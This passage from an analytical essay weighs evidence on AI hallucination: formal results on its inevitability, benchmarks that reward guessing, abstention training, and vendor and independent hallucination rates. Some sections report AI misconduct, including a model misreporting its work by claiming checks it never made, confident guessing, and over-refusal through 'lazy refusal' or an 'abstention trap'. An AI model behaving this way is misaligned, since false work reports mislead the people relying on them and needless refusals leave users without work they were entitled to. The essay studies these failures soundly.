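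This view predates the essay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, and argued that in safety-critical fields adoption lags decades behind invention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on their website, the speaker takes the prospect of self-improving AI seriously but still says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though jobs will change radically.

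Those who think hallucination must be solved first can reply that institutions are slow partly because the models are unreliable. Courts would have less reason to demand verification if models didn't invent cases, so hallucination may cause some of what looks like institutional delay, though how much is unclear. Kapoor and colleagues consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers and note that resistance to them persists. If they are right, matching the human error rate does not guarantee acceptance. That supports their own case, but it weakens the argument that institutions will accept models once they make no more errors than people.

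Kapoor and colleagues also see a limit in the models themselves. They say AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. A program that calls a nonexistent function will fail when someone runs it, so people soon discover that kind of false statement. No such test shows whether a legal strategy is wise or a research question is worth asking. When Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. These are first results from one kind of work, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

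If the chasm between easily verified and open-ended tasks is real, solving hallucination would not be enough to automate the open-ended ones. In a legal motion, it is easy to verify whether a cited case exists, but the decision to ask for emergency relief is open-ended. A model could cite cases perfectly and still need a lawyer to make that decision. Plenty of professional work is more like the citations, though, and catching false statements with little effort might be enough to automate it.

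### Where the two cases disagree on the facts

Much of the disagreement comes down to eight questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Can developers eliminate hallucination at all? If they can't, waiting for a complete solution means never automating, and people who want to wait need a weaker standard.
2. Are hallucination rates falling on the kind of work that professionals do?
3. Do agents succeed every time, or only on average? A company that samples 400 letters is assuming that the model treats the other 9,600 in much the same way.
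4. How do small errors add up over long tasks? An error rate that is harmless in one letter may ruin a project with hundreds of steps.
5. How much professional work fails because of hallucination, and how much because of omissions, missing context or poor judgement?
6. Does checking a model's work cost less than doing the work? Error management makes commercial sense only if it does.
7. Who answers for the mistakes that get through, and will insurers cover them?
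8. Are firms already replacing workers with models that hallucinate, and how fast?

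## Whether hallucination can be eliminated

A program that never hallucinates is easy to build if it doesn't have to be very useful. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a calculator and a database of answers to questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It couldn't draft a legal motion. Employers need to know whether a general-purpose model can be that careful and still answer most of what people ask.

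Two mathematical results, often cited as proof that hallucination can't be eliminated, are correct but prove less than many people think. One concerns models that have only been pretrained, and the other concerns every possible computer program.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that producing a valid text is at least as hard as recognising one, because a model that writes a valid answer has in effect rejected all the invalid ones. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, which contain |V| and |E| texts respectively. They assume, generously, that the training data contain no errors. The generation error rate is the probability that the model produces a text in E.

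They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are texts drawn from the training data and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, the text counts as classified valid, and otherwise as classified invalid. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that this procedure gets wrong. The theorem connects the two rates:

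generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training data. If the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| together make up 70% of its output and 68% of the training data, δ is 0.02.

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Each error makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test, so if the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, it produces that error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. The model may instead give many valid texts too little probability. If δ is small, its low-probability texts must still have about the same total probability as they do in the training data. There are too few valid texts to account for that total, so most of it falls on errors.

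Suppose the training data never mention a person's birthday, so a model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It is right about the 364 wrong dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test. The misclassification rate is therefore 50%, and δ is zero, so the theorem puts the generation error rate at 99.7% or more. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

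### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

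The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed. If one in five of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, there must be many others that don't appear at all, and roughly one in five of the next birthdays anyone asks about will be missing from the sample, so the model will have no information about them.

"At least 20%" is a rounded figure. The full theorem subtracts three terms: δ, one that depends on the number of possible wrong answers, and one that shrinks as the training data grow. With a billion training examples, the last two total about one percentage point, which leaves a floor of about 19%. With only a million, the data-size term alone would subtract almost 12 points. Cleaning the data would not lower the floor, since the theorem already assumes perfect data and allows them to include many examples of "I don't know".

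The singleton rate does not explain every hallucination. Country capitals appear often in training data and, as the theorem suggests, models rarely get them wrong. But published articles also tend to appear many times, on CVs and in other papers' reference lists, and invented references are still among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

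Some errors can be fixed by having the model reason before it answers. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets the right answer, 1. But reasoning can't produce a stranger's birthday or the date of a client's last invoice, and much of what a firm needs to know is of this kind.

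### Why the theorem stops at pretraining

The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, which concerns the probabilities the model gives to texts, not the confidence it states to a user. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that comes next, and a model with a large δ could reduce this penalty just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after post-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for each.

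Because of this term, the bound allows a model that always answers "I don't know" to make no errors. Suppose the training data give a person's true birthday 95% of the time and "I don't know" 5% of the time. The model gives 100% of its probability to a reply that makes up 5% of the data, so δ is 0.95. Twice the misclassification rate is also 0.95, and the lower bound on the model's error rate comes out slightly below zero.

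So the theorem shows that a model which never errs must be a poor imitation of its training data. Developers can accept this, because they use post-training to make a model do something other than imitate. Kalai and colleagues head the relevant passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. The 20% floor for birthdays therefore does not apply to post-trained models such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the paper does not show that such products must always hallucinate.

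### The claim about every computable model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a much broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat both a model and the truth as computable functions, meaning rules that a computer program can follow to turn any input into an output. The truth function gives the one correct output for each input. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if it still gets at least one input wrong however long it is trained.

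Xu and colleagues' proof uses diagonalisation. They number all the models and all the possible questions, then define a set of correct answers in which the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. A small extension of the proof makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

This proves that no program can be right in every conceivable world. Xu and colleagues say the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but that step is weak. They defined the truth in their formal world to contradict the models' outputs, whereas the date of a Supreme Court decision doesn't depend on what any model outputs.

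Xu and colleagues have a stronger argument about problems that take too long to compute. To list every string of 50 letters that uses only *a* and *b*, for example, a model would have to write out more than a quadrillion strings. Kalai and colleagues accept that no AI can overcome such limits, but they count "I don't know" as a valid reply to an intractable question. Xu and colleagues formally define any output except the one correct string as a hallucination, although they acknowledge in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem for individual models does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database or search engine. Many professional products consult such sources.

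Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but argue that it doesn't matter in practice, because infinitely many inputs can still have a tiny total probability. For example, a model might fail on every question longer than a million words. There are infinitely many such questions, but almost nobody asks them. They prove that, with a suitable training method and enough good data, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes. They don't show that anyone has enough data, and the singleton rate suggests that nobody has enough for facts that appear only once in the training data.

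| Result | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues: a pretrained model must make some errors | The model's probabilities stay close to those of its training data | Post-training can teach the model to abstain |
| Xu and colleagues: every computable model hallucinates | One correct output per input; the truth can be any computable function; the model learns only from examples | The model can abstain or consult outside sources |
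| Suzuki and colleagues: the probability of hallucination can approach zero | Enough good data, and knowledge of how long inputs tend to be | Whether anyone can collect the data |

None of these results rules out building a useful model that abstains whenever it would otherwise be wrong, so there must be another reason why the models on sale don't abstain in those cases.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

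Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". However unsure a model is, guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its instructions to graders suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

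*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the Nature version of their paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below shows what each model would score per 100 questions with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score with a one-point penalty |
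|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, whose lower score came from abstaining. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%.

This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked when they wrote the original paper, because it puts much of the blame on the field's leaderboards. The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that there is an incentive to guess, not how much of today's hallucination that incentive causes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy score, so developers evidently can resist the incentive.

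### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and penalise errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that wants the best score should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. Here is how the rule treats an answer with an 80% chance of being right:

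| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 0.75 confidence threshold as 2; the Nature version gives the correct figure of 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that several school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that the same model can guess freely in a quiz but be more cautious about the load limit of a lift. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing. Better scoring would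 expose this overconfidence, but developers would still have to train it away. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask real questions.

### Looking the answer up

Retrieval deals directly with facts that are rare or absent in the training data. A model with the client's file in its prompt doesn't need to have seen the invoice date in training. But if the search finds nothing, the model still lacks the fact, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess. Retrieval is also little help with miscalculation or source errors.

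Developers can train search agents to stop when a search fails, but rewarding only right answers won't teach them to. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore adds a reward for refusing. Refusing takes much less work than a search with many steps, so a fixed reward could encourage what the paper calls "lazy refusal". To avoid this, the researchers first measure how often the model gets each question right. They then reward it more for refusing questions it usually gets wrong than for refusing ones it usually gets right, and they also penalize it if it refuses too often.

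### Training a model to abstain

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the penalty rule itself as the reward in reinforcement learning can train a model to avoid answering. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points and a model is right 60% of the time. Answering everything loses 1.2 points per question on average, while abstaining loses none, so training makes the model less inclined to answer at all, even on questions it gets right. As answers become rare, the model gets less of the feedback that could correct this. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but here that pull weakens at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average score rises from −1.2 towards zero, which looks like progress to a developer tracking it.

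Within ten training steps, models in their experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve. The proof covers simplified models, not the ordinary transformers behind most language models, and in the one run with a larger model the collapse eventually reversed. But other researchers have seen something similar. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers drove models into an "abstention trap" early in training, which kept their accuracy from improving.

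Che and colleagues recommend separating the answer from the decision to show it. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and honest confidence reports. For example, if the model reports 80% confidence, the report scores 0.96 when the answer is right and 0.36 when it is wrong. The operator then withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. In their tests, coverage, accuracy and calibration all improved with this method.

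In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view by a different method. They compared training models to abstain with training them only for accuracy and then withholding their least confident answers. They matched the approaches on *coverage*, the share of questions a system answers, and compared their *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. The tests used three small open models and three sets of factual questions, with no retrieval. Withholding answers after training gave an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, the best of the abstention-trained methods, and won 17 of 27 comparisons.

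That is a narrow win. The practical advantage is that a hospital and a quiz website could use the same model with different thresholds. With TruthRL, even retraining with a different reward for abstaining changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. However, abstaining on doubtful questions doesn't make the remaining answers safe with either approach. At the coverage TruthRL reached with its standard reward, about 27% of its answers were wrong, compared with 26% for the alternative. Larger models with access to search should do better.

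### Checking the answer again

A system can also ask a model the same question several times and decline to answer if the responses disagree, though this misses any error the model repeats. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) describes a checker that tested whether three answers agreed, whether rewording the question changed the answer, and how far the answer overlapped with the documents supplied. On ten questions where two documents contradicted each other, the checker let through seven hallucinations from GPT-4o. The model had consistently followed one of the two documents, so its answers looked consistent and well supported.

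Instructing GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all seven, but the model also refused one of ten questions that it could have answered. Adding the checker did not prevent that refusal. The test had only 50 questions and used models that are now old, so the percentages mean little. But conflict between documents is a realistic problem, since a law firm's files often contain both a superseded contract and its replacement.

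Some evidence suggests that models carry more information about their limits than their answers show. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models just before they produced the first word of a reply. It measured how far each model leaned towards answering by comparing its likeliest first word for an answer with its likeliest first word for a reply such as "I don't know". Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet on average they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

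A model processes text through a series of layers, and Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to the order in which its parts act. Parts that favour answering act in the earlier layers, and parts that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. The researchers then trained a small program to read the activity of those parts and decide whether to answer. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and cut refusals of answerable questions by a factor of 2.5. A system that is better at telling which questions it can answer can therefore produce fewer hallucinations and fewer unnecessary refusals at the same time.

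### What an unanswered question costs

For a system of given ability, though, a more cautious model leaves more questions unanswered. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model hallucinates on 0.05% of all questions and the other on 8%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the first as hallucinating 160 times less, even though it would leave 95% of the work undone.

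The Nature paper gives a more realistic case. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The effect on Gemini 3 Pro, which follows from the scores they report, comes to roughly this for every 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 710 | 280 | 10 |
| Two answers, abstaining if they disagree | 610 | 90 | 300 |

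The check removed 190 false statements and 100 correct answers, leaving 290 more questions unanswered. If a correct answer earns one point and an unanswered question earns zero, the check is worthwhile when a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. Almost any professional error deserves a larger penalty than that. But an unanswered question usually deserves some penalty too, because somebody has to deal with it.

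How much is lost when a model abstains depends on the task. Nothing is lost when no answer is available, as with the birthday of someone who has never made it public. A research memo with one gap is still useful to the lawyer who fills it. But an agent that abstains halfway through filing a tax return leaves a return that nobody can submit, and the person who takes over has to work out what it has already done. If no one is available to take over, as with a chatbot that answers customers at night, the customer gets no answer.

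A system that abstains when its confidence is low leaves staff the questions about obscure facts and contradictory documents and handles the routine ones itself. A firm that automates its research this way still needs researchers who are good at hard questions, but they no longer have easy ones to learn on.

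## Whether hallucination rates are falling

A model's hallucination rate can fall because the model knows more, because it answers less often, or because testers count hallucinations differently. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, yields at least three rates. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats an average of 10.9% without web browsing and mentions a lower average with it. Aigazine reports that 5.8% of the model's responses had at least one major error and that 0.8% of its claims were incorrect. The last two figures are compatible, since an answer with seven or eight claims has that many chances to include a false one.

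Different figures can show opposite trends. Without browsing, GPT-5.1 had an average hallucination rate of 12.7%, down from 16.8% for GPT-5. But by Aigazine's figures, major errors rose from 7.3% of responses with GPT-5 to 8.8% with GPT-5.1. Anyone reading a hallucination rate therefore needs to know which questions the testers asked, whether the model could use tools such as web search, what the testers divided the errors by, and who or what graded the answers.

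### Guessing when ignorant

The best public record of the trend is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. They used a program to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering and other fields, and aimed for questions that only an expert could answer. The models answer from memory, without tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

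One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as no attempt. Another language model grades the answers. The researchers chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the original test because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than did the grades of the three other models they tried.

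If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, the three main scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the correct answer. A rate of 70% means that the model answered wrongly on 70% of those questions, not that 70% of all its answers are false.

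Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The difference is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about 22%. Its hallucination rate is roughly 70%, because the rate counts those wrong answers as a share of the 32% of questions it did not get right. But when it gave an answer rather than declining, it was wrong only about a quarter of the time.

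Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. From those two figures one can work out its other results, which come to roughly this for every 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gets 95 more questions right than Carbon and 175 more wrong. A researcher who looks up every answer anyway might prefer Fable 5.1, but a firm that wants to use the answers without reviewing them should prefer Carbon.

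Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate on the board, 4%. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly. A model with very little knowledge can have an even lower rate. In September 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that answered nothing would have placed fourth of their 36 models on net score.

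These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. They also come from a new version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company cut the test to 3,000 questions in October 2026. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

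### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

Developers also report rates from their own tests, which tend to be much lower. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra* post listed a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Omniscience the same two models had rates of 51% and 92%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both tests found a large improvement, but they give very different impressions of how often Astra is wrong.

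OpenAI changed its own figures during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. The early copies gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By 5:20 that afternoon OpenAI had changed these to 2% and 9.4%, which raised the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's from about three to almost five. By the following evening OpenAI had restored the original figures.

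OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. That defence is reasonable for a score near 60% but poor for a rate of 4.2%, which a few percentage points could double or reduce to almost zero. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute changes are common because the model and the test set-up are still changing before a launch. He would like companies to report what has changed when they revise a number.

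Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, had the more basic complaint that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The margin of error depends on that number. If OpenAI used 500 items, 4.2% would be 21 errors, and the margin would be nearly two percentage points either way. With 5,000 items, it would be about half a point.

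It isn't clear what kind of falsehood the 4.2% measures. OpenAI lists the figure under "Alignment", and the post also describes a "capability-hallucination" test for misleading claims about what the model can do. Astra was a third as likely as Sol to make inaccurate claims of that kind, which is close to the ratio between 4.2% and 12.2%. The 4.2% may come from that test, in which case it has little to do with errors about case law or drug doses.

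OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of ordinary factual errors. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and measured how often each new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates should be much higher than in normal use.

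This way of choosing questions can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose two models are wrong equally often but on different questions. If the testers collect questions on which users caught the older model making errors, the newer one will do better on them without being more accurate overall. The system card does not identify the earlier models, so readers can't tell how much of Astra's improvement comes from how the questions were chosen.

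The results on false reports of work are more relevant to delegation, because someone who receives a finished report from an agent has few other ways of knowing what the agent did. OpenAI gave both models tasks that would normally require a search and made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks that OpenAI had selected to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not made.

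OpenAI's announcements for other models raise similar problems. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records the company's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged, the reduction in inaccurate claims was 37.3%. Both figures come from internal tests, and because they are relative reductions, a hospital can't use them to work out how many false claims remain.

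### With documents or a search engine

A test of memory is harsher than most professional work, because a firm would normally give the model a case file or a search engine. It also doesn't measure the errors a model makes when using sources. FACTS, a suite of four benchmarks from December 2025, tests a wider range of tasks (Google DeepMind, 2025). FACTS Grounding tests faithfulness to supplied documents, FACTS Search tests answers found through web search, and the other two cover memory and images. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 15 models, with an overall score of 68.8%.

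Gemini 3 Pro had a 55% lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search benchmark and a 35% lower one on the memory benchmark. But its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was almost the same, at 88.0% compared with 88.6%, according to Mr Branding (2025), a blog that reproduced the rates. The newer model knew more and searched better, but it guessed about as often when it didn't know something. An employer whose staff always used it with search could have seen errors fall by more than half while the published hallucination rate barely changed.

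Faithfulness to documents is harder to grade than a one-line answer because the grader has to notice unsupported claims. GDP.pdf is a benchmark of 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of real documents. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 31% of attempts, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the grading model receives only the task, the answer and one requirement at a time, without the documents. If an answer included an invented figure that no requirement mentioned, the grading model would have no basis for marking it down. The score is therefore much weaker evidence about what a model added than about whether it found what the task called for.

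Artificial Analysis has tried to close this gap in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. An agent works through 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice, reading case documents and writing work such as memos and disclosure schedules. In the current version, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero even if the work meets every other requirement. This scoring is much closer to how a court would treat the Prince motion. Artificial Analysis added the check in the autumn of 2026, too recently to show a trend.

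### Ten months on the same test

The original AA-Omniscience allows a fairer comparison over time, since Artificial Analysis used it from November 2025 to September 2026. The table lists the models that had the highest accuracy when first tested. Its figures come from Jackson and colleagues, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and Artificial Analysis (2026). The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

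| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (late 2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 (late 2025) | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 73% | 24% |

In ten months, wrong answers fell from between 39% and 49% of all questions to about 24%, a reduction of between two-fifths and a half. The hallucination rate did not show a similar decline, and Fable 5.1's rate of 73% lies between those of the two models that led in November 2025. Almost all of the drop in wrong answers came from models knowing more, which left them fewer questions to guess at.

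The best net score rose much further, from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus to 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Greater accuracy and less guessing both contributed. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra's accuracy was four points higher than Sol's, and its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, that drop would cut wrong answers from about 37 to about 20 per 100 questions.

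Over a longer period, Astra's improvement looks less impressive. Mr Branding lists GPT-5.1 with high reasoning at 51% in December 2025. If that copy is accurate, OpenAI's rate rose sharply between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra only brought it back down. The blog also lists GPT-5.1 without the high setting at 89%, so a firm that chooses a cheaper setting may get a very different rate from the one announced.

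Google's progress is more striking. Its leading model had a rate of 88% at the end of 2025, and Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%. Carbon's figure comes from the new version of the test, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the change of version probably explains little of such a large drop. Removing questions that nearly every model got right should have little effect on a rate that ignores right answers, although the new questions could have changed it somewhat.

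Small differences between published rates are less reliable. In June 2026 The Decoder reported a rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5, using Artificial Analysis' data. Three months later Artificial Analysis gave the same model 63.6%. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because Jackson and colleagues found that net scores barely moved when they repeated the test. The cause could be a change of settings, or Anthropic's practice of sending some safety-flagged questions to an older model, which Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded in about 8% of tasks across its benchmarks. Because the two rates for the same model differ by more than eight points, a vendor's claim to be five points better than a rival on this measure is weak evidence of a real difference.

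### Whether more capable models guess less

Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models did not reliably hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a better net score than several newer models that beat it on most other tests. Among Anthropic's models at the time, the larger ones had higher hallucination rates. Mr Branding lists 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest, 48% for Sonnet and 58% for Opus, the largest.

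Some of Anthropic's later upgrades showed the same pattern. When it came out, Fable 5.1 was the most capable model that Artificial Analysis had tested, and it attempted 93.4% of the questions. The accuracy and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis reports work out to 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions than Fable 5 gave, which left the net score unchanged. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net result.

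Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model's hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. The case for solving hallucination before automating knowledge work depends on this kind of confident error.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are strong counterexamples, as each is more capable and guesses much less. So guessing doesn't necessarily rise or fall with capability. It probably depends largely on how the developer rewards abstention in training. Developers may also have a slight outside incentive to reduce guessing, because a model's hallucination rate now counts for 5% of Artificial Analysis' main index, though accuracy on the same questions still counts for 10%.

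A model can also do well on one test of hallucination and poorly on another. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates of 2025. But on Anthropic's test of questions with false premises, such as one about a law that was never passed, it responded honestly only 56.7% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, did so 80.0% of the time. On multilingual factual questions, it gave wrong answers to only 12.1% but replied "Unsure" to 55.2%.

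The record since late 2025 gives employers some reason for optimism about average error rates, but very little about any particular upgrade. A firm that measured GPT-5.1's errors on its own work and then moved to GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a model that could answer more questions correctly but was much less likely to decline the ones it couldn't. If the firm had stopped reviewing routine answers because of its GPT-5.1 results, it would have needed to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's errors before switching.

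## Whether agents succeed every time

A firm that tests a model on the firm's own tasks often gets a single figure, such as 50% of tasks done correctly. Two very different agents can score about 50% if each tries every task once. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

Running every task five times distinguishes the two agents. Pass^5 is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts. The agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50%, but the coin-tosser scores about 3% (0.5^5 ≈ 0.031). Pass@5, a more generous measure, is the share of tasks on which at least one of the five attempts succeeds. The coin-tosser scores about 97% on that, and the other agent still scores 50%.

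Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run five versions of some code and keep one that works, but it is little use to an employer who wants to release the output without reading it. That employer could give the first agent the half of the tasks it always completes, but could not give any to the second agent, which has an even chance of failing each one.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet attempted 87 benchmark tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. A firm that gave the agent every task it passed in a trial could therefore have given it tasks it would later fail. The variation also depends on the model. On 50 tasks that several models repeated, results varied on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for Sonnet.

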